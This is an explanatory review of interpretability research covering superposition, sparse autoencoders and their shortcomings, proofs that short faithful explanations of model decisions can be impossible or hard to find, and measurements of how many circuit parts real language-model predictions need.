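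A layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a simple task, in which a network had to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. The obvious method uses two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative. When the inputs were sparse, networks with too few neurons for this method learned to use the same neuron for several inputs. A neuron that helped compute one output sometimes wrongly raised another, and a second neuron pushed that output below zero, where the ReLU set it to zero. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be "noisily simulating" larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron.

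The known limits on how many features a network can compute are much tighter than those on how many it can store. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute ANDs, features that are on only when two given inputs are both on. The number of these features that a layer with d dimensions can represent grows exponentially with d. But a network with a fixed number of layers, each d neurons wide, can compute at most on the order of d²/log d of them. With 1,000 neurons per layer, that is roughly 100,000, ignoring constant factors.

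The information in a layer's weights limits how many ANDs it can compute. A layer of d neurons has about d² weights, each holding a few bits. Matching M outputs to M ANDs takes about M log M bits, because there are M! ways to match them. The weights must hold at least that many bits, so M can't be much larger than d²/log d.

This limit applies to a network design that can compute any member of a large family of functions, and a single function may need far fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues proved in 2024 that a narrow layer can make every pairwise AND of its inputs readable at once if few inputs are active. But their result concerns very large networks. One version needs a width proportional to the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, and for a million inputs that power is about 25 billion.

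It is less clear whether training produces networks like these. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. It scored better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, and they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the setup had accidentally added a linear mixture of the inputs to the target. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

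Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. When they raised errors to the fourth power instead, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network handled all 100. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Moving one input's pattern of activity to another input's neurons changed the output as expected in every pair they tested. Training can produce computation in superposition, but in this task it depended on an unusual measure of error.

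The evidence for large trained networks is indirect. If interference limits what a language model can represent, theory predicts that its error should fall roughly in proportion to 1/width. Measurements on public models give an exponent of 0.91, compared with the predicted 1. Gurnee and colleagues found that the sum of three neurons in a language model could pick out one compound word almost perfectly, although each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. However, Shi and colleagues found no trained network for which anyone had listed more features than a layer has dimensions and shown that all of them could be read accurately. Even such a demonstration would not show that the network uses those features, because random, untrained layers also make pairwise ANDs readable. Similarly, Glocker and colleagues could read race from an X-ray network with random weights.

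Superposition may also depend on the network's design. Elhage and colleagues predicted less of it in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons on each input. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found less superposition in toy models of this kind.

### How sparse autoencoders try to undo it

If a few features are active in a layer at any moment, it should be possible to work backwards from the activations to those features. A sparse autoencoder attempts this without knowing the features in advance. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, one for each entry in a dictionary. Its second half, the decoder, gives each entry a direction and adds up those directions, weighted by the numbers, to reconstruct the activations. Training minimizes

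(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the entries' strengths)

The second term penalizes every active entry, so the autoencoder learns to use few at a time. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate an entry and try to name it.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, but on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or part of a word). One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to errors in code or to deception. Raising or lowering an entry's activation changed the model's output in ways that matched the entry's description.

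### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so as much as 35 percent was missing. Larger dictionaries help only up to a point. In the largest one, about 65 percent of the entries never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google:

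unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of entries)^−0.317

By this estimate, the unexplained share is about 31 percent with 16,000 dictionary entries and 22 percent with a million, and it never falls below 18.6 percent. That floor is an extrapolation, and a different method might get below it. The unexplained part is more than noise, because its size is largely predictable from the activations and larger dictionaries tend to fail on the same passages as smaller ones. When Marks and colleagues removed the unexplained part of one kind of activation from their account of a small language model, the account's performance collapsed.

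The explained share is also a poor guide to whether the entries match the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance but closely matched only three directions. Another type recovered nearly all of them on the same data. In real language models, dictionaries with directions frozen at their random starting values scored 0.87 on a test of how well descriptions predict when entries are active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. An entry can therefore have a convincing description even if the model doesn't use its direction.

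Dictionaries also change with the random seed, which sets their starting values. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries from different seeds and found that 94 percent of the entries in the first had a similar direction in the second. They counted directions up to about 45 degrees apart as similar, which is a loose standard because random directions in such a space are nearly at right angles. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the entries that recur across seeds carry most of the useful information. The entries that did not recur tended to fall within the same few dimensions each time, as if the dictionaries described the same small space using different axes.

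A concept can also split into several entries as the dictionary grows. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "scientist" entry that becomes separate entries for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Splitting may reveal finer detail in a concept, but Makelov and colleagues showed that it can also occur when there is no finer detail to find. They generated data with only two true features, and a random dictionary of 1,000 entries achieved a better training score than the best dictionary of two.

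In a related failure called absorption, a specific entry takes over part of a general entry's role. Chanin and colleagues found an entry in a language model's dictionary that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short". A separate entry for "short" carried the information about its first letter. An overseer who trusted the first entry's label would conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists duplicate entries among the known problems.

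### A proof that features can be recovered

Because of these failures, some researchers suspected that superposition makes a network's features impossible to identify even in principle. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proved that this is false for one class of models. In this class the output is a sum in which each term depends on the input's position along a single direction:

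f(x) = σ₁(v₁ · x) + σ₂(v₂ · x) + … + σₙ(vₙ · x)

The directions vᵢ can far outnumber the dimensions, and the response functions σᵢ can have almost any shape. Liu's algorithm recovers both to any desired accuracy by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. Its running time grows only polynomially with the number of features, the number of dimensions and the accuracy required.

The algorithm uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves. A function that varies along only one direction is made of waves that all point in that direction, so it occupies a single line in the space of waves. A sum of n such functions occupies n lines, which are easy to tell apart even if the original functions overlap everywhere. The algorithm searches this space for regions that contain a lot of the function and narrows them until it finds the lines.

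The proof needs several assumptions:

- The user can choose the inputs. Sparse autoencoders usually learn from activations that a fixed set of texts happens to produce, and Liu cites strong evidence that no efficient general method exists when the inputs can't be chosen.
- The model is extremely close to a sum of this form, in a representation space that the user already knows.
- No two directions are nearly identical, and no response jumps suddenly.
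- The responses are nonlinear. Two linear responses v₁ · x and v₂ · x add up to (v₁ + v₂) · x, which is a single response along a third direction, so the outputs can't show that there were two.

The formula describes a network with one hidden layer. The theorem doesn't cover large language models, where dozens of further layers combine the responses again. But it does show that features can be identifiable even when they outnumber the dimensions.

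### Hidden reasons and interference as a reason

When a user does ask about a weapon, the chatbot that refuses such requests has a strongly active weapons feature, and nothing else affects its decision. If the feature's direction is random, it is spread over all 1,000 neurons, so the effective number of contributions is about 333 counted in neurons but 1 counted in features. The decision looks diffuse when described in terms of neurons, but it is not irreducible, because a tool that found the weapons direction would give a short and faithful explanation.

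For the mistaken refusal, by contrast, a perfect dictionary would show that the weapons feature was absent and that 100 unrelated features were active. This would be valuable because the overseer would learn that the refusal was a mistake, but it would not shorten the explanation of why this request crossed the threshold when a similar one didn't, since that depends on 100 overlaps.

In principle, researchers could test whether superposition only hid the reasons for a decision or interference also helped cause it. Elhage and colleagues describe a larger network without interference, and the test would calculate what that network would do with the same features. If it would decide differently, interference was part of the cause. Nobody can run this test on a large model, because it requires a complete list of the model's features.

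### Adversarial examples as interference

An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that cause a model to make an error. Interference is one explanation for why these changes work. In the chatbot example, 100 overlaps of about 0.032 mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.32. If someone could choose which features to raise and which to lower, they could make every overlap push the same way, and the sum would be 3.2. Changing each feature by only 0.16 would then cross the threshold of 0.5. The overlaps rarely line up like this on ordinary inputs, so the network performs well on them and training does little to remove the weakness.

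Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to small input changes more than tripled in their toy models as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition but did not fully remove it until the altered inputs were unreasonably different from the originals.

In a 2026 study that Shi and colleagues review, Stevinson and colleagues tested the explanation with small classifiers that had fewer dimensions than classes. The changes that fooled these classifiers closely matched those predicted by the overlaps between classes. When two classifiers had similar arrangements of directions, changes that fooled one usually fooled the other. When they gave a classifier as many dimensions as classes, the directions moved to right angles and all 1,000 attempts to fool it failed. This is strong evidence that interference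 can cause adversarial examples, although the extra dimensions also gave the classifier more capacity.

The evidence from larger networks is weaker and partly contradictory. In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues found that successful changes were more closely related to interference when the network had fewer dimensions. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately in more robust image models, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features differently and found that it sometimes rises as models become more robust. Both estimates rely on sparse autoencoders, so some of the disagreement may come from the autoencoders rather than the models. Some well-supported theories of adversarial examples do not involve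 superposition.

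## When a short explanation must be wrong

For some models, researchers can prove that a decision has no short, faithful explanation. Each proof covers a particular kind of explanation, such as a list of features or a computer program, and a decision that has no short explanation of one kind can still have a short explanation of another.

### Majority votes and parity

Suppose a model has 10,001 yes/no features and reports disease when more than half of them are yes. One patient has 5,200 yes features. We must fix at least 5,001 of these to guarantee the result whatever values the other features take, but fixing only 200 preserves it about 98 percent of the time if the others vary like independent coin tosses.

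The 98 percent comes from how much the number of yes features varies among the other 9,801. On average about 4,900 of them will be yes, with a standard deviation of √9,801 / 2, or 49.5. The model still reports disease if at least 4,801 are yes, which is about two standard deviations below the average. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites research that people can handle at most about four or five interacting variables at once, but fixing four features preserves the result only 52 percent of the time.

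The 98 percent figure depends heavily on how the other features vary. If each is yes 49 percent of the time instead of 50, the average number of yeses among them falls to about 4,802, and fixing 200 features preserves the result only about 52 percent of the time. Correlations also matter, since if all 10,001 features were near-copies of one cue, fixing a single feature would determine the result in almost every real case.

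Even a correct list can mislead. The patient's 5,200 yes features contain more than 10³⁰⁰ different sets of 200, and every set works equally well. Two auditors could receive lists with no feature in common, each with the same 98 percent guarantee. Each auditor might wrongly assume that the listed features mattered more than the rest. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that for some functions of n yes/no features, the number of minimal sufficient subsets grows in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n. A subset is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee.

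Now suppose the model reports disease when an odd number of its features are yes. Changing any one feature reverses the output of this function, called parity, so the only sufficient subset is all 10,001 features. Accepting less than certainty doesn't help, because even if an explanation fixes 10,000 features, the result holds only half the time when the last is equally likely to be yes or no.

In other models, accepting a tiny chance of error makes the list much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 yes/no features. A yes on the first is worth 1,000 points, a yes on any other is worth one point, and the model approves any case with at least 1,250 points. If every feature is yes, a guaranteed explanation needs the first feature and 250 others. But if the other features are set by coin tosses, the first alone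 leads to approval with a probability above 0.999999, since about 500 of the others will usually be yes. The effective number of contributions to this decision is about 4.

Majority and parity have no short sufficient subsets, but one sentence can state either rule. "5,200 of the 10,001 features were yes" explains the patient's result under the majority rule, and it implies that reversing 200 of those 5,200 would change the result. A list of features can't express this because it can't include a total.

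Koriche and colleagues extend the usual vocabulary by explaining decisions with weighted sums. In their example, a bank charges an applicant 8 percent interest. A list of relevant features would include a low debt ratio and a short credit history. The weighted sum shows that the short history added 11 percentage points and the low debt ratio subtracted 3. The sum also covers applicants whose differences from this one cancel out. But a sum with four nonzero weights would describe the majority vote poorly, because the vote total depends on all 10,001 features.

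### Explanations as programs

Researchers use Kolmogorov complexity to rule out every short description, including those that use concepts nobody has thought of. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Parity has low complexity because a short program can compute it by counting the yes features and checking whether the total is odd.

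Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates a model f. His complexity gap theorem shows that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, g and f must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could be no larger than K(g).

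The theorem applies to every model, but it is hard to use because no general procedure can compute K(f). The size of a network gives only an upper limit on K(f). A network with seven billion parameters might have learned only parity, which a few lines of code can compute. If engineers try to compress a network and fail, a much shorter description may still exist.

The theorem also doesn't determine how often the explanation is wrong. The average error can be zero if some inputs never occur, although Rao argues that it must be above zero. Suppose a model follows a simple rule on all real scans and gives arbitrary outputs on images of random noise. The rule is much simpler than the model, yet it makes no errors on real scans.

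A short explanation of a random function has a large average error. If a function has 20 yes/no features and a coin toss decides its output for each of the 2²⁰ possible inputs, a table of its outputs takes about a million bits. Rao argues, by counting how few functions have short programs, that a shorter explanation will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. He claims this even for explanations nearly as long as the table, which can't be right, because one 60 percent as long could list the correct outputs for 60 percent of the inputs and guess the rest, for an error of about 20 percent. The counting argument does work for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length, which here is about 27,000 characters of plain text.

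Trained models, however, are not random functions. Some outputs of a random function carry no information about the others, so nobody could train a model to predict them. A model that is accurate on new patients must reflect some regularity, and we can't tell from the theorem how long a description of that regularity would be.

Rao also considers smooth functions, whose outputs change gradually with their inputs. One way to explain such a function is to divide the range of each input into intervals and give one output for each combination of intervals. With 20 inputs and ten intervals each, that takes 10²⁰ outputs, but another method might give a much shorter explanation. Rao claims a minimum length for every smooth function, but a function that always outputs 0.5 is smooth and can be explained in one line. The length does grow exponentially with the number of inputs for the most complicated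 smooth functions, which can have a small bump or dip in each combination of intervals independently, because there are far more of these functions than short programs.

### Accuracy against length

An explanation doesn't have to cover every input. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, derive a limit that applies to a model's behavior on one input at a time. They prove that four conditions can't all hold at once: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. If ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits, then

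−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here x is the input, y is the correct output, and Q(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y. The first term is the log loss, which is near zero when the model is confident and right. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y given x. The constant c does not depend on the model, the input or the output.

The proof turns an explanation into a decompression program. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can compute the model's probabilities. A standard coding method uses those probabilities to store the correct output in about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits, with short codes for likely outputs and long codes for unlikely ones. Together, the explanation and the code are enough to reconstruct y from x, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that does so. The term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) accounts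 for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

This inequality sets no minimum length for explaining a single diagnosis. If y is "yes" or "no", a program that prints the right word is only a few bits long, so C(y | x) never exceeds a constant. Suzuki and Wang's definition of complete faithfulness is also easy to satisfy for one input, because the explanation only has to specify the model's output probabilities for that input. If a model always reports disease for a given scan, the word "disease" is completely faithful in this sense, although a doctor couldn't learn from it what the model would report if the scan were different.

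The inequality becomes restrictive again when one explanation must cover many decisions. Suppose the input is a million scans, the output is their million correct diagnoses, and no program much shorter than a million bits can produce the diagnoses from the scans. If a model gives each correct diagnosis a probability of 99 percent, its log loss is 0.0145 bits per scan, or 14,500 bits in total. A completely faithful explanation of all the decisions then needs about 985,000 bits, ignoring the constant. By Suzuki and Wang's figures for English text and reading speed, that is about 31,000 words, or two hours of reading.

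If the model remains accurate on new scans, this length levels off as more scans are added, at roughly the length of the shortest program that is equally accurate. A program that contains the model can reproduce the diagnoses for any number of scans, with a few extra bits to correct its mistakes. Nobody knows the length of that shortest program for a real diagnostic task.

Complexity that comes from randomness doesn't make the explanation longer. If every diagnosis were a coin toss, C(y | x) would still be about a million bits, but even the best model would give each outcome a probability of 50 percent and have a log loss of a million bits, so "Each result is a coin toss" would be a short and completely faithful explanation. The inequality requires a long explanation only when the outputs are predictable but no short program predicts them.

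A chatbot's answer can meet this condition by itself, because it may contain thousands of characters. Suppose a chatbot recites a memorized poem when a user gives the title. No short program can produce the poem from its title, so a completely faithful explanation must be about as long as a compressed copy of the poem. But most of that length specifies the output, which the user already has.

Suzuki and Wang point out that a model's weights are a completely faithful explanation. The weights of a small language model with seven billion parameters, at 8 bits each, take up 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take 14 years. This rules out the weights as a usable explanation but doesn't prove that every other faithful explanation is too long. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they can't calculate how complex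 real tasks are. They hypothesize that no short program can do tasks such as writing text, and their support for this is that nobody had a program that generated text well before large language models.

They conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incompletely faithful, and that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behavior that matter for its use. The advice is reasonable, but their theorem and Rao's theorem are both about complete faithfulness, and neither shows whether the unavoidable errors matter. Measured faithfulness also depends on the test used. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) notes that a test on naturally occurring data measures agreement with what the model normally does, while a test on deliberate changes measures whether the explanation has the causes right.

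An explanation that rounds every disease score to two decimal places may be slightly wrong on every scan without affecting any patient. Another might match the model on every ordinary scan but omit that the model clears any patient whose image contains a certain logo. The second explanation could have the lower average error and still leave out what an auditor most needs to know.

### Why attribution scores can be no better than guessing

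An explanation can also fail because of its form, even when there is only one feature to explain. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

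Two of the most widely used methods have both properties. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to different groups of other features. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one.

Suppose a bank's model predicts the probability of loan approval from income alone. The applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline is a person who earns $20,000. With one feature, completeness alone determines income's score, which is the output at $50,000 minus the output at $20,000.

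| Model | $20,000 (baseline) | $45,000 | $50,000 (applicant) | $55,000 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Flat | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Falling | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rising, with a different baseline output | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |

An applicant who sees a score of 0.4 can't tell whether a raise would help, make no difference or hurt. The last model behaves exactly like the first for incomes near $50,000, but its score is zero, which many users would take to mean that income doesn't matter.

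The theorem generalizes this example. Suppose an auditor uses only the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature near a particular case. Let p be the auditor's worst-case chance of being right when the output rises, and q the same chance when it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that p + q is at most 1 for any complete and linear method. Tossing a coin instead gives 0.5 + 0.5, which equals that limit. The same holds for any other pair of local behaviors, such as being sensitive to a feature or ignoring it.

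The proof works because the scores depend on the model's outputs for baseline inputs, which may be far from the case in question. One can leave the model unchanged near the applicant and alter it elsewhere until income has any desired score. This requires a continuous feature, a baseline that includes some values outside the neighborhood, and a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes. Most neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models aren't, and their scores are exact. A full list of scores for the scan with ten thousand additive cues would be faithful but too long for people to read in practice.

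A worst-case theorem can hold even if the scores are usually informative, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard bell curve, they report that the score for x = 1 and the model's slope there have different signs in at least a quarter of cases. The published conditions are too loose to guarantee this, because the rate depends heavily on the baseline. The result holds when the baseline averages zero, but with n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, the signs disagree in only about 2 percent of cases.

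The paper's experiments are better evidence about trained networks. They used five datasets of tables, such as credit applications, and three of small images, with ten networks trained on each. They tested how well the scores predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including the gradient (the slope of the output at the case itself), did much better on some of the tables. On the images, every method was close to guessing.

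Querying the model directly is often a better way to answer a specific question. An applicant who wants to know whether a $5,000 raise would help can run the model with an income of $55,000. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many random queries it takes to detect whether a model responds to a feature, assuming its output can't change faster than a known rate. Their formula implies that five queries would have a 92 percent chance of detecting that the output changes by more than 1 percent when one feature changes by up to 5 percent. Testing ten pixels together takes about 20,000 queries to reach a chance of about 90 percent.

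The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. At this rate, varying 20 pixels together would take about 200 million queries. Changing one feature at a time takes few queries, but it would reveal nothing about the patient with 5,200 yes votes, because no single change reverses the majority.

### The search for the smallest subset

Even when a small sufficient subset exists, finding it may be impractical. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets of n features, and for a neural network it can be hard to check even one. To confirm that a subset guarantees the decision, a program has to show that no combination of values for the other features would change it.

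Computer scientists measure the difficulty of such problems by how the work grows with the number of features. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also yield fast methods for a large family of well-known problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most experts believe none exists. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-hard for common neural networks, even if the other features are set to fixed baseline values. If the subset must guarantee the decision against any small change in the other features, or preserve it with a stated probability, the problem belongs to a class that experts consider harder still. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guaranteed version remains as hard when features interact only in small groups.

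Subercaseaux and colleagues summarize how the difficulty depends on the type of model.

| Model | Smallest subset that guarantees the decision | Smallest subset for a stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fast | Hard exactly, fast if the probability can vary slightly |
| Decision tree | Hard | Hard, even approximately |
| Neural network | Very hard | Very hard, even approximately |

For a linear model, a program can rank the features by how much they support the decision and add them in that order until the guarantee holds. Calculating the exact probability that the decision stays the same is hard, but a program can estimate it by trying random values for the other features. Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that a bank customer who asks for an explanation that holds for 95 percent of applicants would not mind one that holds for 94.9997 percent. Allowing that small difference makes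 the problem fast to solve, at least when the other features are independent coin tosses.

The path through a decision tree gives a sufficient subset, but it may not be the smallest one. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, proved that for general yes/no functions, no fast method can reliably come close to the smallest size unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) extends this kind of result to trees, which have a reputation for being easy to interpret. For example, with 10,000 features, one case might have a set of ten that preserves the decision 75 percent of the time, while another might have no set smaller than 9,990 that preserves it even 25 percent of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, since the theorem concerns how difficulty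 grows. As the number of features increases, no fast method can reliably distinguish such cases.

Koriche and colleagues proved that finding the best weighted sum with a limited number of features is also very hard when the model is a neural network. They can find good ones by minimizing something easier, the average squared error of the sum's predictions on inputs near the case. The chance that the model decides differently for an input with the same weighted sum is at most (1 + e^−σ)ᵏ times that error, where k is the number of features in the sum and σ measures how close the inputs are to the case. With seven features and σ = 0, which covers all inputs equally, the multiplier is 128. With σ = 3, the multiplier is 1.4, so the guarantee is much tighter, but it covers a smaller range of inputs because each feature has only about a 5 percent chance of differing from the original case.

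These are worst-case results, and Bassan and colleagues note that they don't directly limit how fast approximate methods run in practice. A common method starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, as long as the remaining ones still guarantee the decision. No feature on the final list can be removed without losing that guarantee, but the list may be far from the shortest. Suppose a model approves a loan if A is true or if B, C and D are all true, and one applicant meets all four conditions. If the method removes A first, it ends with B, C and D, although A alone was enough. An auditor who receives a list of 3,000 features therefore can't conclude that no shorter list exists.

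### When errors are certain and when they are only likely

A short explanation must be unfaithful under any of these conditions:

- It presents a list of features as sufficient, but every sufficient subset is longer than the list. For parity, this is true of any list that omits a feature, even if the result only has to hold 51 percent of the time.
- It claims to match the model on every possible input, but it is substantially shorter than the shortest program that computes the model.
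- It claims to reproduce the model's probabilities for a long output or a large batch of decisions that the model predicts accurately, and no short program could predict them as well.
- It describes a random function in far fewer bits than a table of outputs would take. In this case, the explanation is almost certain to be wrong on a large share of inputs.

Any fixed rule that uses complete and linear attribution scores to judge a model's local behavior must also fail for some models in a flexible class, though not necessarily for the model in use.

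Under the following conditions, a short explanation is likely to be unfaithful, but nobody has ruled out a better one:

- The explanation names a few of many small contributions. A total or a new concept might summarize the rest.
- The model has billions of parameters. A much smaller program might compute the same function, or match it on all the inputs that occur in practice.
- A search has found only large sufficient subsets. It may have missed a small one.
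- Small subsets fail when the other features vary independently. They might work on real inputs, where features are often correlated.
- A user relies on SHAP or integrated gradients to predict how a trained network will respond to a small change. The scores did little better than guessing in most of Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, but a direct query could answer the same question.

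## How many parts real language model decisions turn out to need

Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest faithful explanation of a language model's output, but researchers can keep only part of the model and measure how much of the output it still reproduces. The number of parts needed ranges from one direction in the activations to thousands of connections, depending on the behavior, the kind of part counted and the amount of error researchers accept.

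### Keeping some parts and removing the rest

In each layer of a language model, attention heads move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each token with many neurons. Researchers often represent the model as a graph, with activations as nodes and the operations that connect them as edges. A circuit is a part of this graph that they propose to explain a behavior.

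To test a circuit, researchers remove the rest of the model and run what remains. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a standard from Wang and colleagues, who call a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model. This standard is weaker than requiring the circuit to predict the effects of changes correctly. Researchers can repeat the test with circuits of different sizes and plot faithfulness against size to find how large a circuit must be for any chosen level of accuracy.

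When researchers remove a component, they have to replace its output with another value, which may be zero, the component's average over many prompts, or its value on a contrasting prompt. Suppose a model answers "Austin" when a score exceeds 10. Component A adds 8 on every prompt, and component B adds 4 on prompts about Texas and nothing on others, so the score for a prompt about Texas is 12. Setting A to zero lowers the score to 4, so the answer seems to depend on A. Replacing A with its average changes nothing, because the average is also 8, so only B remains in the circuit.

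Both results are correct, but they measure different things. When researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with zeros, the circuit must contain everything needed to produce the answer. When they use averages or activations from a contrasting prompt instead, the circuit can be smaller because it only has to contain what distinguishes this prompt from others. Zeros can also produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use, and if the answer changes for this reason, the change reveals little about the removed component.

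Backup components cause a different problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes AND, OR and ADDER gates within circuits. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, as in an OR gate, removing just one changes nothing. A method that removes components one at a time from the full model would then classify both as unimportant. A method that keeps deleting components until the answer changes would retain one of them, but the behavior would continue if an engineer disabled only that one in the full model.

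### Ordinary next-word predictions

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how the faithfulness of an explanation varies with its size in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Most edges in their computation graphs represent what one attention head carries from one token to another. For a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, the graph for a 100-token prompt has 5,022,103 edges.

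There were too many edges to test every subset, so the researchers started from the prediction and worked backwards, repeatedly adding the available edge that made up the largest share of the input to its node. They then set all the other edges to zero and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the full model's. They did this for subsets of 26 different sizes, using Wikipedia passages that averaged 40 words.

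About 0.1 percent of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. One percent recovered 40 to 60 percent of the total probability, and recovering more took roughly ten times as many edges. For a 100-token prompt, 0.1 percent is about 5,000 edges and 1 percent is about 50,000. Even 5,000 edges are far too many for a person to read, though Kervadec and colleagues reasonably call this sparse.

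These counts may exceed the minimum, because the search may miss subgraphs that work as well with fewer edges. On the other hand, they treat the whole output of an MLP at one token as a single edge, although thousands of neurons may contribute to it. The smaller subgraphs reflect simple statistics such as how common each word is, so recovering the top word doesn't show that they contain everything that led the full model to choose it.

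Predictions tended to need more edges when the model was uncertain or the next word was rare. If the same is true of decisions such as diagnoses, the uncertain cases that overseers most want to check would have the longest explanations. However, explanations of different predictions overlap. In one 14-billion-parameter model, 20 percent of the components accounted for 80 percent of the edges in the 0.1 percent subgraphs across all passages. An auditor could study those components once and reuse the results.

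### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built graphs from features instead of attention heads and MLPs. They got the features by training a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate what a model's MLPs compute. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 percent of test prompts. They left out easy prompts, on which the original model was at least 80 percent confident.

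To study a single prompt, researchers add the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLPs' output back in as "error nodes". The final output then matches the original model's exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. The resulting attribution graph shows how much each active feature raises or lowers other features and the final output. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so a program ranks nodes by their influence along all paths to the output and removes the weakest. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces how much of the behavior the graph explains by 20 percent.

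For one prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, the researchers reported four graph sizes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or removed nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12, but the last 99 nodes add only 0.04. The default is a convention that other researchers have adopted. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses *Circuit Tracing*'s pruning method and keeps the features responsible for 80 percent of the effect on the output. Node counts from such graphs therefore partly reflect the cutoff researchers chose.

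People shorten the graphs further by grouping nodes by hand. In a different acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the answer, so the researchers treated the three as one. They did not measure how well the diagrams account for the output, because they deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that identify a prompt as a math problem.

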